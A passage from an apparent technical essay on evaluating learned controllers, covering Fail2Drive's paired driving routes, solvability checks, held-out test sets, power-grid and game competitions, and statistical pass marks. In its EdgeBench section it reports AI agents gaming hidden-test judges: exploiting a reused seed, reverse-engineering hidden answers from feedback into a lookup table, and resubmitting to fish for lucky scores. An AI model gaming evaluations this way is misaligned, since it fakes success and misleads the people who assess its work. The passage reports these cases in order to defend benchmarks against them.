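Differences in difficulty between test sets can also hide a real loss. Before using identical scenes, Poh and colleagues compared their models in the usual way for a benchmark, with each version on its own test set. LTF, a model that uses only cameras, scored 80.7 with the original split and 80.4 with the new one, a difference of only 0.3 points. On identical scenes the gap was 3.8 points. The baseline without sensors even scored 2.3 points higher with the new split, which Poh and colleagues attribute to the different mix of scenes.

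One remedy is to build paired variants that differ in only one deliberate change. KAGE-Bench did this for images. *LANTERN* (2026), a driving benchmark, has 120 pairs of routes for closed-loop tests, with the same town and weather within each pair. Pairing removes such background differences, but the change itself can still make the task harder. If a tester replaces a crossing pedestrian with a galloping horse, the horse is unfamiliar, but it is also faster and harder to avoid.

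That is why a tester also needs a reference controller as a solvability check. Liu and Chen use a standard measure called regret, the difference between the best score any policy could get in an environment and the score of the policy in question. The best possible score is usually unknown, but it is at least as high as the reference controller's. With J(π, c) again standing for the expected score of policy π in context c,

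regret(π, c) ≥ J(π_ref, c) − J(π, c)

If the policy scores 50 on a variant and the reference scores 93, the policy fell at least 43 points short of what was possible. If the reference scores only 52, the known shortfall is at least 2 points, and the tester can't tell whether the variant is nearly impossible or the reference is poor. This comparison also assumes that both controllers have the same information. A reference that receives the exact position of every car might pass a variant that no policy with a single camera could pass.

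A reference controller's failure does not show that a variant is impossible. In one set of scenes from Bulat and colleagues, a vending machine stuck out into the lane but always left a gap of at least 2.32 metres. A rule-based expert hit the machine in all 36 of its runs, while a learned model, HiP-AD, passed cleanly in 20 of 36. Rather than rely on the expert to decide which variants were passable, Bulat and colleagues measured each gap and compared it with 2.30 metres, the width of the car plus margins for mirrors and clearance. In other sets they included gaps that were too narrow, where the right response is to stop, so that a policy could not do well by trying to drive through every gap.

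### Fail2Drive: 100 pairs of routes

*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) combines paired variants with a solvability check. The benchmark, released in April 2026, runs in CARLA, the simulator used in most academic research on closed-loop driving. It has 100 pairs of routes, and the 200 routes average 219 metres. In each pair, the ordinary route uses standard CARLA material, while the shifted route keeps the same road, starting points and traffic but adds one new element from one of 17 new classes of scenario.

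The classes fall into four categories. Robustness scenarios add something that the car should ignore, such as roadworks in a lane it isn't using. In lateral scenarios, the car has to steer around an unfamiliar obstacle, perhaps a vehicle parked at an odd angle. Longitudinal scenarios require the car to slow down or stop for something that looks unfamiliar, such as an animal instead of a pedestrian. Behaviour scenarios require actions that standard CARLA data rarely shows, such as waiting at a completely blocked road.

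The researchers tested seven learned models with three evaluation seeds each and averaged the results. TCP and SimLingo drive with one front camera, while UniAD, Orion and HiP-AD use six cameras. TransFuser++ adds lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. PlanT 2.0 has no sensors and receives the exact positions of objects from the simulator. Most of these models learned by imitating an expert program, so the results are only indirect evidence about policies trained by reinforcement learning.

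Fail2Drive uses two basic measures. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor that shrinks with each infraction. The success rate is the percentage of runs without an infraction, although, as *AutoAgent0* (2026) explains, driving too slowly or straying outside the route's lane does not count as a failure. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the driving score D and the success rate S:

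H = 2DS / (D + S)

On the ordinary routes, PlanT 2.0 had a driving score of 87.8 and a success rate of 85.0%, so its combined score was 2 × 87.8 × 85.0 / 172.8 = 86.4. On the shifted routes, it had a driving score of 73.3 and a success rate of 58.0%, for a combined score of 64.8. The combined score therefore fell by (86.4 − 64.8) / 86.4 = 25.0%.

| Model | Success rate, ordinary (%) | Success rate, shifted (%) | Combined score, ordinary | Combined score, shifted | Fall in combined score |
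|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 39.1 | 31.4 | 30.3 | 27.5 | 9.1% |
| UniAD | 36.3 | 27.6 | 41.2 | 33.9 | 17.6% |
| Orion | 52.0 | 46.0 | 52.5 | 48.5 | 7.7% |
| HiP-AD | 70.7 | 56.7 | 72.4 | 61.5 | 15.1% |
| SimLingo | 79.3 | 55.0 | 80.9 | 62.2 | 23.1% |
| TransFuser++ | 78.5 | 61.1 | 80.8 | 67.5 | 16.5% |
| PlanT 2.0 | 85.0 | 58.0 | 86.4 | 64.8 | 25.0% |
| Rule-based expert | 97.0 | 95.3 | 96.3 | 94.6 | 1.7% |

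The success rates of the seven learned models fell by an average of 22.8% in relative terms. The average success rate fell by 15 percentage points, from 63% to 48%. Orion and TCP had the smallest falls in combined score, but they started from much lower scores, and both still scored below HiP-AD, SimLingo, TransFuser++ and PlanT 2.0 on the shifted routes.

The reference controller is a rule-based program called PDMLite-F2D. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (Zimmerlin, Beißwenger et al., 2024) describes the original version, PDM-Lite, which plans a path, predicts where nearby road users will be over the next two seconds, and sets its target speed to zero if its predicted position overlaps with theirs. PDMLite-F2D's combined score fell from 96.30 to 94.65, or 1.7%, on the shifted routes, so as a whole they are passable and hardly more difficult for a driver with the right rules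 and full information. If PlanT 2.0 had also lost only 1.7%, it would have scored about 84.9 on the shifted routes instead of 64.8. This estimate is rough because extra difficulty may lower a weaker driver's score more than a nearly perfect driver's.

The shift also changes which learned model comes first. PlanT 2.0 leads TransFuser++ by 5.6 points on the ordinary routes but trails it by 2.7 on the shifted ones. The order also reverses in the driving score and the success rate. Anyone choosing by the ordinary scores would have picked PlanT 2.0, which did worse on new events even though the simulator gave it the location of everything. A lead of 2.7 points on 100 routes is small, though, and TransFuser++ might not keep it on another set of scenarios.

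### The blocked road and the painted wall

Gerstenecker and colleagues focus their breakdown by category on the four models with ordinary combined scores above 70. These models' combined scores fell by an average of 19.9% over all the routes. The average fall was 53.6% in the behaviour category, 33.6% in the lateral category, 7.2% in the longitudinal category and about 4% in the robustness category. The models were fairly good at ignoring irrelevant objects and braking for unfamiliar ones, but often failed when they had to do something new.

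In the blocked-road scenario, trucks, vans or hay bales close the whole road. The car has to stop and wait 60 seconds for the simulator to remove the obstacle, and can then finish the route. If the obstacle stayed, a car that correctly stopped would lose points for not finishing. Bulat and colleagues found this problem on a road that two parked cars had closed or nearly closed. SimLingo made contact with the cars in all 12 runs and had an average driving score of 52.2, while the models that always stopped averaged between 37.8 and 40.6.

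PlanT 2.0's combined score on the blocked road fell by 69.5%, the largest fall of the four. Its input included the obstacles' true positions, so poor perception does not explain the failure. Gerstenecker and colleagues think it had overfitted to the exact sizes and positions of the obstacles in its training data, and they had also found such shortcuts in earlier experiments with altered inputs. TransFuser++'s score fell the least, by 26.7%, but it did not stop reliably either. In one run it detected a vehicle blocking the road and still planned to drive on at full speed.

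The wall scenario also closes the road for 60 seconds. In four of the five cases, the wall has a large picture of a road on it. All four models' scores fell from around 100 to 0, so none completed any run successfully. SimLingo treated one picture as a continuation of the road and identified a car in it. At another wall, it tried to change lanes and crashed. The pictures cannot fully explain the failures, because the models also failed at the plain brick wall, and TransFuser++ had lidar, which measures the distance to a surface regardless of what is painted on it.

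Comparing a shifted route with its ordinary counterpart is less informative when the shifted route contains a blocked road or a wall. When an animal crosses the road in a shifted route, a pedestrian crosses at the same place in the ordinary one, so the comparison isolates the effect of the unfamiliar appearance. But the ordinary counterpart of a blocked road or a wall is an open road, with no obstacle at all. A model that never stops for any obstacle could score 100 on the open road and 0 at the wall. That is a serious failure, but we can't tell from the drop in score how much of it is due to the wall being unfamiliar.

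Other evidence suggests that the type of blockage matters. The same TransFuser++ that ships with Fail2Drive stopped in all 12 runs when Bulat and colleagues blocked the road with parked cars. Learned policies can also handle some of Fail2Drive's own blocked roads. The standard CARLA scenarios contain no such event, but the policy in *RoG-DAgger* (2026) slowed down and stopped on these roads, where SimLingo often kept its speed and crashed. The *RoG-DAgger* policy was trained partly on situations it had reached in its own driving. Its success rate over all the shifted routes was about 11 percentage points higher than SimLingo's.

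### What the expert's score leaves open

Gerstenecker and colleagues extended the rules of the expert, PDM-Lite, to cover the new scenarios. This makes the expert a better solvability check, since its purpose is to show that a solution exists. But the small drop in its performance is not evidence that rule-based driving generalises better than learned driving, because its programmers knew the new scenarios when they extended the rules. The original PDM-Lite might have failed many of the same routes.

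The expert's average success rate also doesn't show that every class is solvable. The 100 shifted routes are divided into 17 classes, or about six routes per class. With a success rate of 95.3%, the expert could fail nearly five routes on every attempt, and those could make up most of one class. A tester who wants to rely on the result for a particular class therefore needs the expert's success rate on that class.

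The expert's success also doesn't show that a camera-driven policy has enough information to pass. As an extra check, the benchmark's code repository, autonomousvision's *Fail2Drive*, lets a person drive the routes with a keyboard. If a person can stop in time using only the picture on the screen, the simulator's hidden data isn't essential.

CARLA can give different results from run to run, even with a fixed seed. When Bulat and colleagues ran one variant five times with the same seed, each run had a driving score of either 53.7 or 32.2. The runs matched exactly until a collision and then diverged. A difference between single runs of two paired routes may therefore be due to chance rather than the deliberate change.

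CARLA's graphics and traffic are only partly realistic, and Gerstenecker and colleagues limit their claims to simulation. They argue that robustness in CARLA is necessary but not sufficient for robustness in the real world. That is reasonable for models trained in CARLA, but a policy trained on real video could drive well on real roads and still fail in CARLA because the simulated images differ from its training video.

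### Had the models already driven in the test town?

All 200 routes are in Town13, a CARLA map of about 100 square kilometres. The new events were not in standard CARLA, but the roads may not have been new to the models, and the evidence on this differs from model to model.

| Model | Training data | Did it include Town13? |
|---|---|---|
| TCP | Bench2Drive | Almost certainly |
| UniAD | Bench2Drive | Almost certainly |
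| Orion | Driving by Think2Drive, the expert used for Bench2Drive | Probably |
| HiP-AD | Driving by Think2Drive | Probably |
| TransFuser++ | Driving by PDM-Lite | Probably |
| PlanT 2.0 | Driving by PDM-Lite | Probably |
| SimLingo | Driving by PDM-Lite | Unclear |

The tested versions of TCP and UniAD were trained on the dataset released with the *Bench2Drive* driving benchmark (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2024). A 1,000-clip subset of this dataset covers 12 towns, according to *ReasonPlan* (2025). *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026) reports a labelling fault in every town of the dataset except Town12 and Town13, which implies that the dataset includes Town13.

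*BLUE* (Ling, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists Think2Drive as the expert that Orion and HiP-AD imitated. Think2Drive's developers never released the program, so other researchers can imitate it only through the Bench2Drive data. Both models had therefore probably trained on Town13.

Zimmerlin and colleagues trained TransFuser++ both with and without Town13. Fail2Drive's repository supplies a version labelled "all_towns", which is probably the one in the results. PlanT 2.0 also exists in both forms, but the main version described in *PlanT 2.0* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2025) was trained on Town13. Ling and colleagues name PDM-Lite as the expert for SimLingo, but this doesn't establish whether SimLingo trained on Town13, because PDM-Lite has produced training data both there and elsewhere.

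Both routes in a pair run along the same road, so familiarity with Town13 alone could not cause the drop in score between them. Familiarity may have raised both scores, as the results of Poh and colleagues suggest. It could also have widened the gap, if a model had memorised how to drive a stretch of road and kept driving that way when something blocked the road. Fail2Drive therefore tests new events in a town that most of the models probably knew. Testing new events and new roads together would require a map that none of the models had trained on.

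## Keeping the test environments unseen until training ends

Fail2Drive's routes are public, so only a rule against training on them keeps them out of later models' training data. Such a rule works only if designers know what their data contains, and the uncertainty about Town13 shows that they often don't. It is safer to withhold the test environments until the controller is finished.

### The order of work

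In the water tank example, a company has trained a controller, and an outside tester has prepared 40 variants of the tank with different pumps, gauges and patterns of demand.

The company first has to freeze everything that affects the controller's actions, including the code that processes the gauge readings and any backup rule that can override the policy. If the company could still adjust the backup rule after seeing the variants, it could tune the controller to the test without changing the trained network.

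Next, the company records proof of the freeze, for example by computing a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters calculated from a file's contents. Changing a single number in the network produces a different hash, and there is no practical way to build another file with the same hash. The company sends the hash to the tester, who notes the date. Anyone can later recompute the hash from the tested files and check that it matches. In a competition, it is simpler for entrants to hand over the controller itself.

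The tester should make a similar commitment, because a tester who can change the variants after seeing the controller could choose ones that the controller happens to pass or fail. To prevent this, the tester can publish a hash of the 40 variants before the freeze and release the files afterwards. Both sides should also agree on the acceptance criterion and the number of trials before the freeze.

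The tester opens the variants only after training ends, then runs the controller on them in a single official test, which may include hundreds of episodes. Simulators crash, so the rules should list in advance which faults justify repeating an episode. Otherwise people will tend to look for faults only in the episodes that went badly. The tester then reports the results for every variant, along with any repeated episodes.

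After that, the company needs a new set for its next official test. Suppose it learns that its controller overflows the tank when the gauge lags by 10 seconds. Its engineers should fix this, and the new controller may then pass all 40 variants. But that pass is much weaker evidence than a pass at the first attempt, because the engineers used the results to improve the controller. The company can add the 40 variants to its tuning environments.

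### What late release rules out, and what it doesn't

If the variants never left the tester's computer before the policy was frozen, the policy cannot have memorised their layouts or otherwise overfitted to them.

Keeping the test environments unseen does not stop designers from guessing how the tester makes the variants. If the tester has published an earlier set of cart-pole tests, all with pole lengths between 0.3 and 0.7, the designers can write a program that generates similar poles and train the controller on a million of them. The next official set will be new, but almost every pole in it will closely resemble one used in training.

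The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how developers can train a language model for a private test without seeing it. The foundation's two earlier benchmarks consisted of puzzles in which the solver has to work out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. Official scores came from private puzzles, but these resembled the public ones. A developer can have a model write and solve similar puzzles, check the answers automatically, and train the model on the reasoning that succeeded. After millions of puzzles, the model may have practised nearly everything in the private set in some form.

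The foundation believes this has happened, whether deliberately or not. Its evidence is that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the benchmark's number code for colours in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor the code. This strongly suggests the model had trained on ARC puzzles, but it doesn't show that anyone had mass-produced imitations.

Guessing the tester's generator makes the score misleading only when the generator stands in for something broader, as when a few hundred puzzles are used to test reasoning in general. If the generator covers the conditions that the controller will meet, designers should train on similar conditions, and Whiteson and colleagues would call this fitting rather than overfitting.

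To fix this, the foundation made the private environments different in kind. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games without instructions, 25 public and 110 private, and the private games share few mechanics with the public ones. A tester of water-tank controllers could likewise hold back a whole type of change, such as a leak, instead of new values for the gauge lag. Such a test is harder to prepare for but also harder to interpret. A low score might mean that the new type of change is impossible to handle, so the solvability check matters more. For ARC-AGI-3, ten people tried each game, and the foundation considered only games that at least two of them had completed.

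### Open and secret designs

The "open" and "secret" test designs of Whiteson and colleagues differ in how much the designers know about the generator. In the open design, they know the whole family of environments and how likely each one is. They can draw as many tuning environments as they like, and the evaluator then draws new ones for the test. Only the outcome of that draw is secret, so any laboratory can test a new controller years later on fresh draws from the same family and compare the scores.

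The open design is weak because the published family may not match the conditions of use. In the helicopter example, the designers may have limited information about typical winds. If the family includes winds of up to 10 metres a second and the real ones reach 15, a policy can keep the helicopter hovering almost perfectly in every test and then crash it in use. Whiteson and colleagues call this "uncertainty overfitting", because the designers have relied too heavily on an uncertain guess about the conditions.

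In the secret design, the designers receive a fixed set of tuning environments and never learn the distribution they came from. The evaluator tests the controller on other environments from the same distribution. Many distributions could have produced the tuning environments, so the designers have a reason to build a controller that would work in most of those distributions. The secret design is also practical because nobody needs to define the distribution. An evaluator with a few hundred recorded weeks from a real power grid can give some to the designers and keep the rest.

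Designers can't run the test themselves if the environments must stay hidden from them until training ends. They need a neutral third party whom everyone trusts to keep the environments secret and treat all the controllers alike. Whiteson and colleagues think this is feasible for a competition, where the entrants take the test at about the same time and the organisers have to keep the environments secret for only a few months.

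Comparing controllers over many years is much harder because the same environments would have to stay hidden the whole time, which Whiteson and colleagues consider probably infeasible. Organisers could use new hidden environments each year, but then if the best score rises from 60 to 70, the controllers may have improved or the new environments may be easier. An organiser who has kept the old frozen controllers working can find out by running them on the new environments.

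Whiteson and colleagues also propose a design that protects against uncertainty overfitting without secrecy. The evaluator first draws a family at random, such as a site with light winds or one with strong gusts, and then draws several environments from that family. The designers know which kinds of site are possible but not which ones will come up, so they can't rely on a single assumption about the wind. Someone still has to decide which sites to include.

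### The 2020 power-grid competition

*Learning to run a Power Network* (L2RPN) is a series of competitions in controlling simulated electricity grids. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes the 2020 edition, which attracted over 300 participants and used separate datasets for training, tuning and testing.

Each controller had to run a grid for a week in five-minute steps. A power line that carries too much for too long disconnects automatically. Its load then shifts to other lines, which may disconnect in turn and cause a blackout. The controller could reroute power cheaply by changing connections at substations, or change the output of generators at a higher cost. The run ended as soon as any customers lost power.

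The score for each week ran from −100, for an immediate blackout, to 100. A controller scored 0 if it lasted as long as one that did nothing, and 80 if it completed the week. The last 20 points were for reducing operating costs, and nobody won any of them, so 80 was the practical maximum.

The competition had two tracks. In the robustness track, an opponent program disconnected heavily loaded lines at random times. In the adaptability track, the mix of power sources changed. The training data came from five mixes with 10% to 30% renewable energy, and the test used mixes that the entrants did not know.

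Entrants could download training data equivalent to hundreds of years of operation. The competition began with a warm-up phase, in which the organisers improved the software and adjusted the difficulty of the tuning set. They then fixed the environment and opened the feedback phase. Entrants submitted controllers, and the organisers ran them on hidden tuning scenarios and reported how long each controller survived in each one. Entrants could then improve their controllers and resubmit, and they made more than 2,700 submissions in this phase. For the final test, the organisers' system automatically ran the controllers on 24 new hidden weeks, two for each month of the year.

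The best teams finished in the same order as in the feedback phase, with similar scores, except for UN_aiGridOp, which had won a contest for openly shared controllers during that phase. It lost 10 points in the final test, which Marot and colleagues attribute to overfitting. This was a large drop, since its final scores were only 34.72 in the robustness track and 16.76 in the adaptability track. Only the final test revealed that this team's feedback score was too high and that the other leading teams' scores were about right.

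The final test also suggested that a late improvement by the winner, a team from the Chinese technology company Baidu, was real. In the robustness track, the team had been stuck at around 45 points, like its closest rivals. Ten days before the end, it introduced an evolutionary search for the policy's parameters, which raised its score by about 10 points. After weeks of feedback, the gain could easily have been overfitting, but the team won the final test with 59.26 points, more than 12 ahead of the runner-up.

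The tuning and test weeks came from the same distribution, so the final test could detect whether a controller was fitted to particular tuning weeks, but not whether it was fitted to the organisers' way of generating weeks. This matters most in the adaptability track, where the entrants did not know the test mixes. A shared distribution implies that the tuning weeks used the same mixes. If so, the entrants had already been choosing controllers that did well on them during the feedback phase.

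Even so, there were seven weeks, out of 24 in the adaptability track, that no controller completed. All seven had 27% or 32% renewable energy, while at least one controller completed each week with 17% or 22%. The 32% mix lay just outside the training range, although the organisers described the test as staying within it. But 27% was well inside the range, so extrapolation cannot explain all the failures. A grid with more wind and solar power may be harder to run.

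Some of the seven weeks may have been impossible to complete. Marot and colleagues judge what is feasible from the best entrants' results, but this works only for the weeks that someone completed. The robustness track had nine unfinished weeks, almost all in winter, when demand is higher and the lines are more heavily loaded.

### Two other competitions from 2020

The CityLearn Challenge, which Vázquez-Canteli, Dey and colleagues (2020) describe in *CityLearn*, followed the same three steps with buildings. Controllers had to smooth out electricity demand by storing and releasing heat and cold in four groups of nine simulated buildings, each group in a different climate. Teams trained their controllers on a "design" dataset and then submitted them. The organisers ran the submissions on an "evaluation" dataset, with the results on a public leaderboard. A third, "challenge" dataset decided the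 final ranking.

The organisers divided each score by that of a simple rule-based controller, so a score below 1 means the learned controller did better. The four teams finished with 0.879, 0.967, 1.028 and 1.068, so two did worse than the simple controller. Vázquez-Canteli and colleagues list only the final scores, so their results don't show how much each team's score worsened between the leaderboard and the final test. The organisers later published all three datasets, which is useful for research but means the challenge dataset can no longer serve as an unseen test.

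*Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (Mohanty, Kolobov and colleagues, 2021) describes the Procgen competition. Entrants knew the 16 public games of the ProcGen suite, but the organisers created four more and kept them secret. Entrants submitted code for training a policy, and the rules banned them from including trained networks. For the generalisation ranking, the organisers used each team's code to train policies on 200 levels of every game, including the secret ones, and tested those policies on 1,000 randomly drawn levels.

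The competition therefore compared learning methods. A good result on a secret game means that the method can learn a game its designers had never seen, not that a frozen policy can play one. OpenAI's *Retro Contest* (2018) had a similar limitation. It used levels of the video game Sonic the Hedgehog made for the contest, but each algorithm could practise on a test level for about 18 hours of game time.

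The four secret games in the Procgen competition had also been used for scoring before the final. One of them, caterpillar, counted for half of every score in Round 1, and all four were part of Round 2. Entrants never had access to the games themselves, but teams qualified for the final on scores that already depended on these games. The final score was an average over all 20 games, so the secret ones made up only a fifth of it. The organisers also took each team's best result from three trials, so the published scores are somewhat higher than a typical trial would give.

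### How much leakage can change a score

The CARLA driving simulator has 20 official validation routes in Town13, averaging 12.4 kilometres. PlanT 2.0's usual training data includes driving in that town. To see how much this helped, Gerstenecker and colleagues trained another version without any Town13 data. They measured both with a normalised driving score, a version of the usual score that works better on long routes.

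| Model | Score with Town13 in training | Score without Town13 | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlanT 2.0 | 28.6 | 13.4 | 53% |
| TransFuser++ | 4.94 | 2.12 | 57% |

When trained without Town13, PlanT 2.0 still completed 83.4% of the distance on average, compared with 90.6% for the usual version, so its lower score mainly reflects more infractions. The rule-based expert that PlanT 2.0 learned to imitate scored 61.55. Testing only the usual version would suggest that PlanT 2.0 drives nearly half as well as the expert by this measure, but the version that was new to the town scored about a fifth as much as the expert.

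Familiarity with the town may not explain the whole difference. Almost 40% of the original training data came from Town13, and Gerstenecker and colleagues replaced that share by repeating examples from the other towns. The version trained without Town13 therefore had as many examples but less variety, which might have made it worse in any new town. A cleaner comparison would replace the Town13 data with an equal amount of equally varied driving from elsewhere.

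The routes had also influenced the design of PlanT 2.0. Gerstenecker and colleagues ran their main comparisons between versions of the model on them, including those that helped decide how the model represents its planned path. This is a normal use of validation routes, but it makes them tuning environments, so even the 13.4 may be slightly too high as an estimate for an unfamiliar town.

In ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (July 2026), information leaked through the scores alone. The benchmark gives AI agents at least 12 hours for each task. An agent works in one isolated software environment and submits its solutions to another, the judge, which contains the hidden tests and returns feedback.

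In one of the tasks, the agent has to produce a controller for a simulated two-legged robot. While the benchmark was in development, the judge ran every submission on a single episode with the same random seed. One agent's controller scored 301.5 on the judge's seed but averaged about 12 over 100 episodes in a local test. The developers concluded that agents could infer what the reused seed looked like and optimise for it. They changed the test to use several hidden seeds, and they do not count the 301.5 as an official result.

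Using a single episode is an extreme case because there is only one set of conditions to fit. The mistake is easy to make because a fixed seed gives repeatable scores, which look reliable.

### How repeated scoring turns a test set into a tuning set

Designers learn something about a test from every score they receive, and they learn faster when the feedback is detailed. In another EdgeBench development task, which involved prediction of fluid flow rather than control, the judge returned the size of the error for each hidden case. Over more than 400 submissions, an agent used these errors to work out the hidden answers. It then submitted a table of them and scored a perfect 1.000, while the best solution based on physics scored 0.165.

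Repeated scoring also distorts results when nobody is trying to extract information, because the best of many attempts is usually a lucky one. Imagine 60 controllers that are all equally good and would average 50 points over a very large number of environments. On a particular test set, chance adds or subtracts some points for each controller, with a standard deviation of 4. If these errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, then

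expected best score = 50 + 2.3 × 4 ≈ 59

The designers pick the controller that scored 59 points, but it will average 50 again on a new set of environments. This 9-point bias is 2.3 standard deviations. The factor grows with the number of attempts, from about 1.5 for 10 attempts to 2.5 for 100 and 3.2 for 1,000. A larger test set reduces the standard deviation and therefore the bias.

During EdgeBench's development, one agent exploited repeated submissions when asked to write a program that plays the dungeon game NetHack. It recognised that more variable scores would give it a better chance of a very high one, so it removed a fixed random seed from its program and kept submitting. Over 311 submissions, its best score was 1,501 and its average was 484.

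In *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Usaratniwart, Gao and colleagues (2026) openly use repeated scores for optimisation and keep other environments for the test. Their method, GERS, is meant for cases where the owner of a private system will run a policy and report its score but won't share any other data.

GERS trains policies for simulated robots in a single standard environment and scores them in 25 tuning environments, where two physical properties, such as the robot's mass and the friction of the floor, are between 0.1 and 3 times their normal values. In each round, GERS tries 60 adjustments to the reward. It briefly trains a policy with each one and scores it over four episodes in each tuning environment. The scores determine which adjustments it tries in the next round, and the best policy becomes the new starting point. A full run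 has 100 rounds, so GERS scores 6,000 candidate policies in the same 25 environments.

The final test uses 100 other environments from the same range. The table gives average test scores over five repetitions. The middle column is for policies trained directly in the standard environment and the 25 others.

| Task | Trained only in the standard environment | Trained in all 26 environments | GERS: trained in one, scored in 25 |
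|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 527 | 907 | 927 |
| Hopper | 622 | 1,260 | 1,674 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,563 | 4,956 | 3,992 |
| Ant | 2,155 | 2,741 | 2,566 |

On average, receiving only scores from the 25 environments helped about as much as training in them. With only five repetitions, none of the differences between GERS and the other two methods was statistically significant after Usaratniwart and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons. They point out that the gains may come partly from picking the best of many policies rather than from better rewards. Either way, the 25 environments influenced the final policy even though it never trained in them, so they could not serve as its test.

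Usaratniwart and colleagues found no sign that the policies had overfitted to the 25 environments. Test scores rose along with the tuning scores throughout. It probably helped that the search could adjust only one weight for each variable in the robot's state and actions, and that every round used new random starting positions. L2RPN's leading teams also went through a long feedback phase without a noticeable loss of performance. Reusing a tuning set thus doesn't always do much harm, but in both cases the evidence came from environments not used for tuning.

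As in L2RPN, the test environments came from the same range as the tuning environments, so they couldn't show whether the policies had become too specialised to that range. Separate trials raised the two properties to as much as 4.5 times their normal values. The policies usually coped when only one property exceeded 3 times its normal value, but did much worse when both did.

An organiser who must reuse a hidden set can at least slow the leakage of information about it. After problems during development, EdgeBench limited the number of submissions, imposed waiting times between them and gave less detailed feedback where it could reveal the hidden answers. L2RPN's report on each scenario helped entrants more than a single average would have, but it also revealed more about the tuning set. That was acceptable because the organisers had another set for the final test.

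A published score also needs a date and a description of the test set and setup. When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the best language model scored 0.5% on its 55 "semi-private" games. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7% on the same set in the standard setup and 99.9% in one that preserved the model's earlier reasoning. Testing on these games goes through the AI companies' own servers, which creates a small risk of leaks. None of these scores include the other 55 private games, which ARC Prize guards more closely for its competition.

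## Setting the pass mark and the number of trials

Before the freeze, the water-tank company and the tester agree on an acceptance criterion, which needs a performance measure, a threshold and a number of trials. Changing any of these after seeing the results can turn a failure into a pass.

### Why the training reward is a poor pass mark

Designers choose a training reward to help a policy learn, and it may not match what users care about. The tank policy might earn 1 point for every second near the target level and lose 50 points for an overflow. That may train a good policy, but an overflow would still raise the total reward if it allowed 51 more seconds near the target. Training pushes the policy towards anything that raises the reward, including loopholes the designers never noticed. A separate measure, such as the highest water level in each run, may help the tester find them.

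Sensible measures can disagree. Suppose a tester runs two controllers once in each of 20 tanks. Each run's score is the percentage of time the water is within 10 centimetres of the target, and a run succeeds if it scores at least 80. Controller A scores 96 in 18 tanks but overflows the other two, scoring 40 and 10. Controller B never overflows a tank. It scores 84 in 15 tanks, 76 in four, and 0 in the last, where the gauge reads so high that B never fills the tank far enough.

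| Measure | Controller A | Controller B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 88.9 | 78.2 | A |
| Success rate | 90% | 75% | A |
| Overflow rate | 10% | 0% | B |
| Worst score | 10 | 0 | A |
| Average of the worst 10% (two tanks) | 25 | 38 | B |

The average score corresponds to average return, the usual measure in reinforcement learning, but many good runs can offset a disastrous one. The success rate counts scores of 79 and 0 equally as failures. The overflow rate, a constraint-violation rate, measures the harm directly, but it would also be zero for a controller that never switched the pump on.

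The worst score depends on a single run and can only fall as the tester adds runs, so it is comparable only between controllers tested with the same number of runs. The average of the worst few per cent, known as conditional value at risk, is steadier but needs many runs, because the worst 5% of 20 runs is a single run.

If overflows are the main concern, a reasonable criterion would limit the overflow rate and require a minimum success rate. A would exceed the overflow limit, whatever its average. The success threshold also needs to be set before anyone sees the scores. Lowering it from 80 to 75 raises B's success rate to 95% and leaves A's at 90%, so someone who knew the scores could choose the threshold that made their preferred controller win. Measures conflict in real tests too, as two scores do in the study of the learned stunt manoeuvre.

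### What 300 runs without a failure show

Suppose the criterion is an overflow rate of at most 1%, and the controller completes 300 runs without an overflow, each in a freshly drawn tank. If the true overflow rate is p and the runs are independent, the probability of seeing no overflows in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

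For n = 300, the bound is 0.99%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives the same formula for side effects in small medical trials. A quick approximation of the bound is 3/n.

A single overflow in 300 runs would raise the bound to about 1.6%. The tester would then need about 473 runs in total, with no further overflow, to get back to 1%. But adding runs whenever a controller fails gives bad controllers extra chances to pass. A tester who wants the option of stopping early or continuing can use a sequential test, which is designed to control the error rate even when the results are checked repeatedly. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), a survey of robot hands, describes one that needs up to 32% fewer trials than earlier procedures.

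According to the same survey, papers on robot hands typically report 10 to 20 real trials per condition, without confidence intervals. Even if a policy succeeds in all 20 of 20 trials, the lower bound of the two-sided 95% interval for its success rate is only 83.2% (*Physical AI*, 2026). For a policy that succeeds about half the time, *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated robotics benchmark, puts the margin of error at roughly 30 percentage points with 10 trials and 10 points with 100.

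A criterion based on an average score needs a different bound. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) lists Hoeffding's inequality among the standard choices. It requires only that the scores are independent and stay within a known range. For scores from 0 to 100, the true average is, with 95% confidence, at least

observed average − 100 × √(ln 20 / 2n)

With 100 tanks, the last term is 12.2 points. An observed average of 90 would therefore support a claim of about 78.

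All these bounds apply only to tanks drawn in the same way as the tested ones.

### Why 1,000 episodes can be worth only 39

The 300 runs used 300 different tanks. Testers often have far fewer environments and run many episodes in each, perhaps 50 episodes in each of 20 tanks. Those 1,000 episodes are not independent evidence about new tanks, because if one tank has a pump that the policy can't handle, most of its 50 episodes will go badly for the same reason.

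To work out what the episodes are worth, write the result of episode j in environment i as

Y_ij = μ + a_i + e_ij

Here μ is the policy's average over the whole family, a_i is how much better or worse it does in environment i, and e_ij is the luck of a single episode. Suppose these last two terms vary independently, with variances σ_b² (between environments) and σ_w² (within one environment). Two episodes in the same environment share a_i, so the correlation between them is

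ρ = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²)

Averaging m episodes in one environment reduces the effect of luck but leaves a_i unchanged, so the variance of that average is σ_b² + σ_w²/m. Averaging over k independent environments divides this by k. With σ² for the total variance σ_b² + σ_w², the variance of the overall average is

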